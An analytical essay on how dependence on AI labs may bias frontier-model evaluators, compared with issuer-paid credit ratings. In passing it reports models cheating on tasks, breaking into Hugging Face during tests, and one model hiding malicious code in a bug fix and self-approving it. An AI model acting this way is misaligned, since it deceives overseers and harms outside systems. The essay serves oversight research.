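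Another sign of bias is a cluster of results just on the permitted side of a limit, which researchers found in pollution readings from factories in Gujarat, India. Few AI evaluations have numerical limits that would allow this check. One exception is CoBench, which tests whether a model can diagnose problems from Anthropic's past research. Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% could fully substitute for its research staff. Mowshowitz gives scores of 50.3% for Mythos 5, 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 62.8% for Model 2. None is close to the limit, but three scores are too few to reveal a pattern.

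Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 is more suggestive. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest available answer was a chance below 50%. According to METR, five of the 16 participants first gave some other answer. Anthropic asked those whose answers implied more risk to clarify. It then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, explaining that the five had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, though METR had only summaries of the conversations. Still, rechecking only the worrying answers will tend to make the results more reassuring. Anthropic could have avoided this by also questioning some of the participants who first gave the lowest answer.

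That leaves two kinds of evidence that already exist in some quantity: reports by evaluators with and without ties to the developer, and events that followed favourable verdicts.

### Evaluators with and without ties

METR is a useful case because it has evaluated models both with and without the developer's help. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) reported no significant evidence of autonomous abilities beyond those of existing models. A few weeks later, METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) reached the same conclusion and placed R1 roughly level with the best models of September 2024. METR had no affiliation with DeepSeek and ran both models through another company's servers. Yet less than two weeks before the V3 report, it had used much the same terms to describe o1 and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it tested in partnership with their developers.

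The June 2025 report on six DeepSeek and Qwen models was no harsher. METR ran each model eight times on each of 131 tasks and checked suspicious runs by hand. The newest DeepSeek model tried to cheat in 15 of its 1,048 runs. METR reported this without saying whether anyone should use the model.

If ties to the labs made METR lenient, it would probably have been harsher on companies it had no ties to. It wasn't, which is weak evidence against bias. But the Chinese models were less capable than the American ones. If METR had called DeepSeek's R1 too dangerous, it would have had to explain why it had not said the same of o1-preview, which came from OpenAI, a lab whose cooperation it needed. Leniency towards OpenAI could therefore have carried over to DeepSeek. The Chinese models were also already public, so advice against releasing them would have come too late.

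An evaluator's ties to developers bring information as well as pressure. METR spent roughly one working day trying to elicit the best performance from each Chinese model, less than it had spent on some earlier models. For GPT-5, by contrast, OpenAI gave METR the model's full reasoning and background information, which allowed a more confident assessment than usual, according to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*. An evaluator without ties might be milder because it knows less. Some of METR's sharpest criticism has come from partnerships. METR reported GPT-5.6 Sol's record level of cheating in a post that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve, and it called Anthropic's argument about automated research inadequate in a review that Anthropic could have vetoed.

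The US government was much harsher about DeepSeek. In September 2025 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and published the results in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. When evaluators used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from a user's task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

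These are large differences, and they may well be accurate. But the centre had no ties to DeepSeek and strong reasons to find fault with it. It was instructed to study Chinese models under a presidential plan for AI leadership, and it is also the American industry's main contact in government. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". An evaluator can be biased against a developer as well as for one, so we can't infer from the harsh tone how a neutral body would have written. The subject also differed, since METR was measuring what models could do alone, while the government was mostly measuring how easily other people could misuse or hijack them. Even so, the centre's experts said only that the shortcomings might pose risks, and the nearest thing to advice against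 using the models came from Lutnick, a politician.

A fairer comparison would involve two evaluators with the same access to the same unreleased model, only one of whom hoped to work with the developer again.

### What happened after favourable verdicts

Later events can show that a verdict was wrong only if it covered the risk that materialised. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that during safety testing its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then began searching its own records and by 9 September had disclosed four break-ins, all during cybersecurity tests in which a configuration error had connected its models to the internet.

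According to a letter to Anthropic from the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, the earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, and Anthropic started its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. In one incident, Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a malicious software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then persuaded itself that they were simulated.

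Two favourable verdicts from that spring were about catastrophes, and a few break-ins during tests are compatible with a very low risk of catastrophe. METR (2026) had agreed in March that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. In its April report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The incidents do more to weaken the reasoning in Anthropic's August report, which relies partly on the company noticing if its models repeatedly misbehaved. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's tests had given models unintended internet access 141,006 times, and nobody there noticed until events at OpenAI prompted a search.

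METR's study of internal agents came closest to a judgement on this kind of danger. METR considered whether agents might act without permission and whether the companies would stop them, and its conclusion was fairly worrying. The study did not cover break-ins at other organisations during tests, and METR investigated the Hugging Face incident only afterwards.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, attributes the August rise in Anthropic's misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" mainly to a UK AISI test in late July. The institute had removed the models' usual safeguards and deliberately given them internet access. It ran one challenge 122 times, and in ten of those runs a model acted against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, the model hid malicious code inside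 a genuine bug fix for a public software project, then used a second account to approve the change.

Here an outside evaluator's unfavorable finding did lead Anthropic to change its rating, but Mythos 5 had already been in use since June. METR's earlier verdict on the model addressed a different question, whether it could automate long research projects. Anthropic's risk reports don't rate cyberattacks separately, as ai.rud.is points out, so there was no earlier cyber rating for the test to contradict. Anthropic also did not say that its earlier misalignment rating had been wrong. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" and raised the rating as a precaution. Mowshowitz was inclined to call the risk "medium" and doubts that these labels have strict definitions.

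Anthropic did revise an earlier verdict on biological weapons. Its February 2026 risk report had listed real-time classifiers among the protections. In August, Anthropic disclosed that the classifiers had not been running from May 2025 to April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where contractors rate and test models. About 50,000 people had used those platforms, for around 133 million exchanges. According to The Next Web, many of the vendors that supplied these workers could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers that the safeguards were meant to stop. Anthropic retrospectively raised its February rating for known biological and chemical weapons from "very low" to "low".

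The safeguard had failed for eleven months. Anthropic later had another model search the contractors' messages, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All except 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from people testing the safeguards. Anthropic found no sign of worrying misuse in those 62, so apparently no one had exploited the failure.

METR had not approved this part of the February report, and stated in its review of the section on automated research that it had not looked at the chemical and biological sections. The mistaken verdict was Anthropic's own, and pressure on evaluators is a poor explanation for it. The setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off the log of exchanges they would have flagged, so Anthropic's staff could not use that log to notice the problem. An outside reviewer who read only the written argument would have missed the gap too. Finding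 it would have required checking whether the classifiers were running on the contractors' traffic.

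## Payment by the party being judged: evidence from credit ratings

Researchers can check credit ratings against outcomes, which nobody can yet do for AI evaluations. Rating agencies have graded bonds for more than a century, and borrowers have since repaid or defaulted on most of them. Most agencies now use an issuer-pays model, in which the borrower, who wants a good rating, pays the agency. If being paid by the party they judge makes judges lenient, the effect should be visible in bond ratings.

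### How an agency rates a bond

The issuer of a bond is the company or government that borrows money by selling it. A rating agency publishes an opinion on how likely the issuer is to repay, on a scale from AAA down to D, for default. Bonds rated BBB- or better count as investment grade. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, dominate the business. For an ordinary corporate bond, an analyst studies the company's finances and proposes a rating, and a committee votes on it.

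Structured debt takes more work to rate. A bank pools thousands of mortgages and sells claims on the homeowners' payments in slices called tranches. The bottom tranche absorbs the first losses, so the top one loses money only after losses have wiped out all the tranches below it. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crash, followed one such deal that Citigroup assembled in 2006. Moody's used a computer model to simulate how the mortgages would perform under many combinations of interest rates, unemployment and house prices. The predicted losses determined how large the lower tranches had to be to protect the top ones.

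About 78% of the deal received a AAA rating. The AAA tranches paid investors between 0.04 and 0.24 percentage points more than a benchmark interest rate, while a tranche that S&P rated BB+, just below investment grade, paid 2.5 points more. The bank therefore had a strong incentive to make the AAA share as large as possible.

Banks then pooled the middle tranches of many mortgage deals and sliced them again to make collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). Rating agencies gave much of this debt AAA ratings too.

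### Why issuers began to pay

Until about 1970, investors paid for ratings by subscribing to the agencies' publications. Subscribers could share the ratings with people who had not paid, and photocopiers probably made that easier. Moody's started charging issuers in 1970, and S&P did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. Issuers were willing to pay because a good rating lowered their borrowing costs. The agencies also gained access to confidential information that issuers would not have given the public.

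Government rules then made ratings harder to do without. Under one US rule, a bank holding BBB securities needed five times as much capital as a bank holding the same amount of AAA or AA securities. Other rules barred some funds from buying low-rated debt.

The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) concedes that issuer payment creates a conflict of interest but argues that it gives markets a stronger and less biased signal than payment by investors or governments would.

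The conflict of interest in issuer-paid ratings has at least three parts. An agency may favour an issuer because the issuer pays it, even if the issuer has no other agency to use. An issuer that can choose among several agencies can use the one with the most favourable opinion. An agency may also rate a client leniently today because it hopes to rate the client's future deals. These can occur separately. For instance, if a regulator assigned agencies to issuers at random, issuers would still pay but could no longer choose.

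### The effect of payment

S&P began charging bond issuers four years after Moody's did, which created something close to an experiment. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the two agencies no longer differed. A stronger economy or a general change in the bond market cannot easily explain S&P's increase, because it would have affected Moody's ratings of those bonds as well.

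The effect was small. Jiang and colleagues put the average rise at about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a category. This saved the typical issuer roughly 0.1 percentage points of interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, either because the fees were likely to be higher or because the issuer had more to gain from a better grade. This pattern makes it harder to argue that ratings rose because S&P had found a better method at about the same time.

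The comparison cannot show which level was right. S&P may have been too harsh when investors paid, and its ratings may have become more accurate when they rose. Settling that requires comparing the ratings with later defaults.

*Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compares Moody's, which is paid by the issuers it rates, with Rapid Ratings, a smaller agency paid by its subscribers. Moody's changed its ratings less often and was slower to identify companies at risk of default, even after the researchers allowed for its preference for stable ratings. Rapid Ratings also ranked companies by risk more accurately.

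But the two agencies differ in more than who pays them, and other comparisons give different results. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compares three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and either similarly or less accurate. If the source of payment mattered most, S&P and Fitch should have differed from Egan-Jones in the same direction.

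Investors may also want high ratings. A fund manager, for example, may want a bond that pays high interest but can hold it cheaply only if its rating is good. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which would suit such a client. So charging investors instead of issuers changes whom the agency is tempted to please, but may not remove the pressure to rate generously.

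### Opinion shopping with honest raters

Opinion shopping means choosing, or threatening to choose, the assessor most likely to give a favourable result. It can inflate ratings even if every rater is honest.

Suppose a bond deserves an A, and each rater is equally likely to rate it correctly, one step too high or one step too low. If the issuer hires one rater and publishes the result, the errors cancel out over many bonds.

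Now suppose the issuer asks two raters, whose errors are independent, and publishes only the higher rating. The published rating is too low only if both ratings are too low, which has a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. It is too high if at least one rating is too high, which has a probability of 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9. On average, the published rating is 5/9 − 1/9 = 4/9 of a notch too high.

| Raters the issuer asks | Chance the published rating is too high | Chance it is too low | Average inflation, in notches |
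|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 56% | 11% | 0.44 |
| 3 | 70% | 4% | 0.67 |

With three raters, the inflation is two thirds of a notch, even though every rater gives its honest opinion. If one treats a notch as a category, this is more than three times the effect that Jiang and colleagues measured. An investor who knew that the issuer had asked three raters could correct for the inflation by subtracting that amount. It misleads only investors who don't know how many opinions the issuer collected or who don't consider it.

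The size of the effect depends on how much the raters disagree. If they could be wrong by two notches instead of one, every figure in the last column would double. If they always agreed, the issuer would gain nothing by approaching several raters. Skreta and Veldkamp made this point in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009). In their model, each agency's estimate is unbiased, but the published ratings become biased as securities grow more complex, because complexity makes the estimates vary more.

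*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models a market in which rating agencies can deliberately inflate their ratings and some investors take ratings at face value. In the model, two competing agencies can serve investors worse than a monopoly, because an issuer denied a good rating by one can go to the other. Inflation is more likely in a boom, when more investors are trusting and an agency risks less by misleading them.

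Eric Kolchinsky saw this at Moody's, where he ran the unit that rated CDOs backed by subprime mortgages. Kolchinsky (2010) testified to the Commission that he had managed to refuse only one especially questionable deal. The banker went to another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

Fitch's growth into a serious rival to Moody's and S&P allowed researchers to test whether competition has this effect more widely. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011), Becker and Milbourn found that as Fitch gained ground, the two older agencies' ratings rose, became worse at predicting default, and were less closely matched to the interest rates investors demanded. But Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings were rising for other reasons. When Bae, Kang and Wang controlled for unobserved differences between industries in *Does Increased Competition Affect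 Credit Ratings?* (2015), they found no significant link between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. The harm from competition is therefore in doubt for ordinary corporate bonds.

The evidence on structured debt is stronger, but studies conflict on how the harm came about. If issuers were hiding unfavourable ratings, securities with only one published rating should have done worse, because a missing second rating might have been a bad one. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2010) reports that agencies did later downgrade such securities more often. But *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, by Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, found the opposite for CDOs. AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those with one rating, even though investors had paid more for tranches with two ratings. The paper also found that an agency tended to adjust its results upward when its competitor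 was using more lenient assumptions.

In what is called catering, an agency that would have given a worse rating matches its rival's instead, so the issuer has no bad opinion to hide. An outsider who counted how often bankers rejected an agency's rating would then see very little shopping, even though the threat of shopping was changing the ratings.

### Clients who will be back

An agency that hopes to keep a client has a reason to be lenient even when no rival is bidding for the current deal. Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured debt ratings*, tested whether agencies favoured the banks that brought them the most securitisation business. They controlled for many measures of credit risk and for lasting differences between issuers, so a bank that always produced good deals would not distort the result. Agencies still gave better ratings to the issuers that brought them more business. The effect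 was strongest for very complex deals, where a favour is harder to spot, and during the credit boom.

Agencies can also favour a client by not downgrading it. Some companies have loans whose interest rate rises if an agency downgrades them. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) found that agencies were slower and less likely to downgrade these companies when doing so would raise their borrowing costs, especially if they were among the agency's most profitable clients. Accurate raters might be expected to act faster in these cases, because higher interest costs make a struggling company more likely to default. S&P and Moody's had by then reached settlements with the US government over their mortgage ratings, but the paper concluded that these had not stopped the inflation of ratings.

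Former Moody's staff have described how such favours came about. Mark Froeba, who left as a senior vice president in 2007 after ten years there, told the Commission that the company let bankers keep particular analysts off their deals and ask for more "flexible" ones. According to his testimony in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*, analysts' worst fear changed during his time there from getting a rating wrong to being singled out for losing market share or damaging relations with a client. Another former Moody's officer, Richard Michalek, told a Senate panel that deals worth more than $1 million in fees had a "must say yes" atmosphere, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Credit rating executives say they were pressured to give good ratings* (2010).

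These witnesses spoke after the crash, when they had strong reason to distance themselves from the ratings, and a senior manager at Moody's denied that bankers could have analysts removed. But the witnesses' accounts fit the statistical results. Kolchinsky testified that no one ever explicitly ordered staff to lower standards. Managers circulated market share figures and asked staff to explain every deal they had missed, and this was enough to lower standards.

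### Leniency or honest error in the mortgage boom

Moody's rated $869 billion of mortgage securities AAA in 2006, and 83% of that amount was later downgraded. Phil Angelides, chairman of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, gave this figure at a hearing in June 2010, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Warren Buffett Testifies at FCIC Hearing* (2010). In 2006, Moody's gave AAA ratings to more than 30 mortgage securities every working day, while only four American companies held that rating at the time of the hearing.

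Such a failure could have happened without any leniency. Moody's had built its models partly on data from good years, and gave little weight to the possibility of a sharp nationwide fall in house prices. It introduced a model for subprime mortgages only after the housing market had peaked. Warren Buffett, whose company was the largest shareholder in Moody's, told the Commission that nearly everyone in America had been wrong about house prices. He had an interest in that explanation, but many people with no stake in the agencies had made the same mistake.

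*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) separates the two explanations by comparing a leading agency's ratings of 916 CDOs with the output of its own main model. An error in the model would affect both, so any gap between them had to come from the people using it. In their working paper, Griffin and Tang report that the actual AAA tranches were on average 12.1% larger than the model implied.

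Analysts are supposed to use their judgement when a model misses something, but the likely reasons for an adjustment explained little of the gap, and the adjustments were largest for the CDOs to which the model gave the smallest AAA share. If the analysts had been correcting the model's mistakes, the CDOs they adjusted most should have held up about as well as the others. Instead, those CDOs later suffered the most severe downgrades. This is the best evidence that some of the inflation came from leniency, but it covers only one agency and one product, and it doesn't show whether the analysts were thinking of the fee, a rival agency or the client's next deal.

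The same rating also came to indicate different levels of risk for different kinds of debt. Treasury & Risk's *Big Spenders Rank Higher* (2011) reports research on Moody's data in which 1.8% of A-rated corporate bonds defaulted, against 27.2% of A-rated structured securities. No A-rated government defaulted over the 30 years studied. Although inflated, the ratings still ranked securities by risk. The Progressive Policy Institute points out that even among mortgage securities and CDOs, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years.

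### Whether reputation restrains raters

The usual reply is that an agency can sell its ratings only if investors trust them. Investors will stop trusting an agency whose AAA bonds default, and issuers will then stop paying for its ratings, so over the long run an agency should earn more by being accurate than by pleasing any one client.

Reputation does seem to have worked as a check at Moody's for a time. In 2000 Kolchinsky advised against rating a deal backed entirely by loans to telecommunications companies. Moody's lost the fee, but his managers praised his work, and many such loans soon defaulted. Froeba thought that even in the boom years, Moody's rated accurately wherever it faced no competition. Reputation could also explain why researchers find only modest distortions, or none, in the ratings of ordinary corporate bonds.

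Concern for its reputation restrains a rating agency less when a single line of business becomes very profitable. *Rating the Raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) presents a theoretical model in which an agency stays honest only if enough of its income comes from sources other than complex products. Otherwise, it will at some point gain more by inflating ratings, even though this damages its reputation. Before the crash, structured finance brought in close to half of Moody's rating revenue.

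A boom also delays the punishment for inflated ratings. While house prices were rising, homeowners who could not keep up their payments could sell or refinance, so even securities that had been rated too highly looked sound. By the time the defaults came, the agencies had collected their fees several years earlier and had often already paid the managers who earned them. After Moody's became a separate public company in 2000, it paid its senior managers partly in stock, which gave them a direct interest in how the market valued the company's growth.

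Not all customers punish inflated ratings, either. An investor who buys AAA bonds to satisfy a capital rule needs the rating itself and may not care much whether it is accurate. *Do Rating Agencies Benefit from Providing Higher Ratings?* examines what happened when Moody's and Fitch recalibrated their scales for municipal bonds, which raised many ratings at once. The change was defensible, since American cities seldom default and the old scale had been harsh on them. But issuers also gave both agencies more business after it, and the agencies earned larger fees and gained market share.

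### What carries over to AI

A handful of labs build nearly all frontier models, so an evaluator that loses one lab loses much of its work. The banks that Efing and Hau studied were similarly important to the rating agencies, and received better ratings. An AI evaluator may stand to lose access to the next model rather than a fee.

AI models are also complex enough for competent evaluators to disagree about them. METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.4 more than halved on review. Disagreement of that size lets a lab shop for a favourable result if it can choose whose results appear. Suppose that three candid evaluators each have an 80% chance of flagging an unsafe model, independently of the others. If the lab published only the most favourable result, a negative verdict would appear only if all three flagged the model, and the chance of that is 0.8³, or about 51%. Labs do choose which outsiders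 test their models, but this is not evidence that they have chosen them for leniency.

The comparison with bond ratings also fails in other ways. Evaluators have no standard scale for frontier models, so nobody can measure whether a lab's favourite evaluator is a fifth of a category too generous. A scale also makes poor ratings routine. Agencies paid by issuers give them every day, and issuers accept them because a bond with a poor rating can usually be sold at a higher interest rate. For example, three CDOs bought the BB+ tranche of Citigroup's 2006 deal. Payment by the party being judged can therefore explain why verdicts would be somewhat too kind, but it doesn't explain well why evaluators almost never issue negative ones. For that, evaluators would have to be in a position closer to that of Kolchinsky's unit, whose main alternative to giving the client the rating it wanted was losing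 the deal.

AI also has very little that corresponds to default data. Bond defaults are public and dated, and researchers needed thousands of them to detect the effects described here. An AI evaluator could be too lenient for years without any event exposing it, so its reputation would restrain it less than a rating agency's does.

METR takes no fee from the labs, so the effect that Jiang and colleagues measured does not apply to it directly. A lab's choice among evaluators, or METR's hope of being invited back, could still influence it. However, a lab has less reason to shop around than an issuer does, because no investor or capital rule requires it to obtain a favourable outside verdict. If it expects an unfavourable one, it can usually release the model without an outside evaluation.

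## How AI evaluators depend on the labs they assess

An evaluator depends on a lab if the lab can take away something the evaluator needs, or if the evaluator has personal reasons to want the lab's goodwill. Money is the obvious example, and the history of credit ratings suggests that it makes evaluators somewhat more lenient. But METR takes no money from labs and the UK AI Security Institute is publicly funded, and neither has published advice to hold back a model.

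### Four kinds of dependence

Income is the simplest kind. An evaluator may charge a lab fees, or accept its grants or investment, and the lab can stop paying.

Access means permission to test a model before its release, or to see what the lab keeps private, such as the model's full written reasoning or records of how staff use it. A lab that gave access to one model can refuse access to the next.

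Computing credits let an evaluator use a lab's models for free. Labs charge customers by the token, a short fragment of text that a model reads or writes, and an AI agent that works for hours uses a great many tokens. If an evaluator would have spent $1 million on tokens and a lab supplies them free, it can spend that money on salaries instead, so the credits are worth as much to it as a $1 million cash grant.

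Staff and social ties arise when an evaluator's employees used to work at a lab, hope to work there, or have friends or spouses there. The lab doesn't create these ties, except by offering jobs, and they can influence a judgement without anyone at the lab intending it.

Access is the hardest of these to replace. An evaluator that loses a donor can look for another, and one that loses its free tokens can buy some. But if Anthropic stops sharing its unreleased models, nobody else can supply them. The evaluator could still test the models once they were public, but that would be too late to prevent their release, and it would see none of the company's private information. An evaluator that takes no payment from a lab can therefore still depend on it.

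The labs have promised little outside testing. OpenAI's safety framework provides for it only if the company decides that a deployment warrants a deeper look, and then only "when available and feasible". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades the labs' policies, gave OpenAI 25% for its commitment to let third parties repeat its evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the present system as one in which a few developers participate voluntarily, served by a small number of specialised private evaluators and government agencies.

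Evaluators have some leverage too. A lab that wants a credible outside opinion has few evaluators to choose from, and dropping a well-known one can bring bad publicity.

Even so, an evaluator has reason to avoid a harsh verdict. Suppose it hopes to test ten more models from a lab, with a 90% chance of being invited each time, and thinks a harsh verdict would cut that chance to 60%. It would expect to lose three evaluations. A self-interested evaluator would mind losing the work, but even one that cared only about public safety might soften its verdict to keep the chance of finding dangers in those three models. This could happen without any threat from the lab. Because the same reasoning applies at the next evaluation, a well-meaning evaluator could postpone its harshest judgement for years.

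### Who pays for evaluations

The broadest evidence on evaluators' income comes from *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, which traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. It mapped 519 evaluations, about seven per card. The labs ran 68% of them internally, and outside organisations ran the remaining 166 or so, just over two per card.

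According to the study, outside evaluation is thin. Different labs use the same evaluators and in some cases fund them. The rest of the evaluators' money comes from the same few philanthropic, corporate and government sources.

Even if many evaluators drew their funders at random from a limited pool, a few funders would turn up several times. The study therefore compared the actual concentration of funders with what chance would produce, and found it significantly greater. Three evaluators with the same main funder may share that funder's interests and blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three evaluators with separate funders.

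The figures cover only what evaluators and funders disclose, and the labs write the system cards, so any evaluation a lab chose not to mention is missing. A count also gives a quick benchmark the same weight as weeks of expert testing. Most importantly, funding data cannot show whether evaluators paid by labs reached more favorable conclusions than the others. Finding out would require comparing what they wrote about the same models, as researchers did with bonds.

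### METR's money and its working relationships

METR is funded mostly by donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (which provided its first large grant), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made by frontier lab employees or at their direction.

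METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens" from the labs and uses them for its everyday research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

METR could probably now afford to buy more of its tokens. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), it had been seeking about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work in 2026. The new commitments are nearly five times that total, though donors may pay them over several years. With that much money from other sources, METR could keep operating if any lab stopped giving it credits.

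METR needs access to the labs, and its reliance on donations may add to that need. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, presents the *Frontier Risk Report* as METR's main achievement and stresses the "unprecedented access" it required. If donors give partly because METR has access to the labs, a lab that withdrew that access could hurt METR's fundraising even if it had never paid METR anything.

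METR admitted in a footnote that its need for good working relationships had influenced that report. The footnote is attached to a sentence thanking the participating companies for allowing more editorial independence than in earlier projects. METR also explained there that it had not designed the exercise to provide "robust accountability", and that companies could, for example, withdraw silently.

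The footnote also says that METR tried not to invite conspicuous comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. This concession may matter more than the unflattering claims METR left out. Comparison is one of the few ways to criticise a lab without an agreed standard, because an evaluator can say that one company's safeguards are the weakest of four without saying how strong safeguards ought to be. The lab ranked last would also have had the most reason to leave the exercise. METR's restraint therefore made it harder for the public to learn which company was most likely to have a rogue deployment.

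### Evaluators that labs pay

Apollo Research, by contrast, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair compensation, as in established industries, and says it generally asks for the market rate. It refuses any fee that depends on the outcome of its work and takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a lab must stay out of evaluations of that lab.

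In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, the organisation that had housed it, to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It cited fast-growing market demand for its research and evaluations, and set up a separate team to build safety products, beginning with software that monitors AI agents. Sales to other customers could make Apollo less reliant on evaluation fees, but a lab that Apollo criticises may also be a potential customer for the software.

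Banning fees that depend on the result stops a lab from paying more for a better verdict, but the evaluator still has an incentive to please the lab to win its next contract. Efing and Hau found that this incentive influenced ratings of structured debt.

The consultancy Accenture became Anthropic's first embedded evaluator in September 2026. Its staff will work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. It will attack models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation.

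Anthropic announced that it will pay for the work directly. It said the money should come from pooled or government sources, but that neither exists yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Stanciuc also notes that Accenture is already the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

Accenture is so large that losing this contract would hardly threaten its survival, whereas METR would lose much of its subject matter if Anthropic shut it out. But Accenture uses Claude extensively and makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so a finding that Claude was unsafe to use would be awkward for it. It also has good reason to want faults found before its clients find them. Accenture has not yet published results from the partnership that would show which motive is stronger.

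A month later, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it looks for evaluators that hold no equity in the lab they assess and do not depend on it financially or operationally. In the same announcement, it gave METR employee-like access. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They therefore depend on Anthropic operationally, at least in the everyday sense.

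This dependence is hard to avoid if outsiders are to learn more. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that most third-party evaluators have had no access to a lab's live internal systems, which makes it difficult for them to judge whether its internal safeguards are good enough. An evaluator working inside a lab can find out much more, but it also has more to lose if the lab asks it to leave.

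### Government institutes

A government institute doesn't need fees or donations, but public funding doesn't guarantee it access to unreleased models. UK AISI has one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world and enough public money to donate to METR, yet Anthropic could still leave it out of the pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1.

A law can require labs to accept outside auditors. Illinois now requires large frontier developers to retain a third party every year to audit their compliance with its AI safety law, SB 315. However, the developer still hires the auditor, and compliance with a framework is a narrower question than whether a model is safe.

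Access seems to explain better than income why METR, Apollo and UK AISI so rarely object, since all three need it from the labs. If fees were the main reason, the evaluators that charge labs should be the mildest, but the only published advice against deployment came from Apollo, which favours charging them. One case proves little, especially as Apollo published its policy on fees six months after giving that advice and became a company later still.

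### Former colleagues, spouses and job offers

Few people know how to evaluate a frontier model, and many of them have worked at a lab. In September 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. METR examined the Hugging Face break-in, and one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. METR had also recently hired someone from Anthropic. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the labs are well suited to judging what models can do.

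Evaluators have tried to set standards for such ties. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of third-party evaluators, publishes AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent work. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), these cover access to models, fees that depend on results, and when an evaluator should step aside. METR helped write them, according to its *Careers* page.

The blog post *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard is full of loopholes. The standard's checklist covers whether any evaluator works for the lab or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but not jobs that evaluators recently left or hope to get. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, treats a competing interest as relevant if it arose in the 48 months before an author submitted a paper.

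Bak-Coleman's best example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but it could still correctly answer "No" to the AEF-1 checklist's question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman also found that a METR researcher who had left OpenAI worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, and that the checklist did not record this history.

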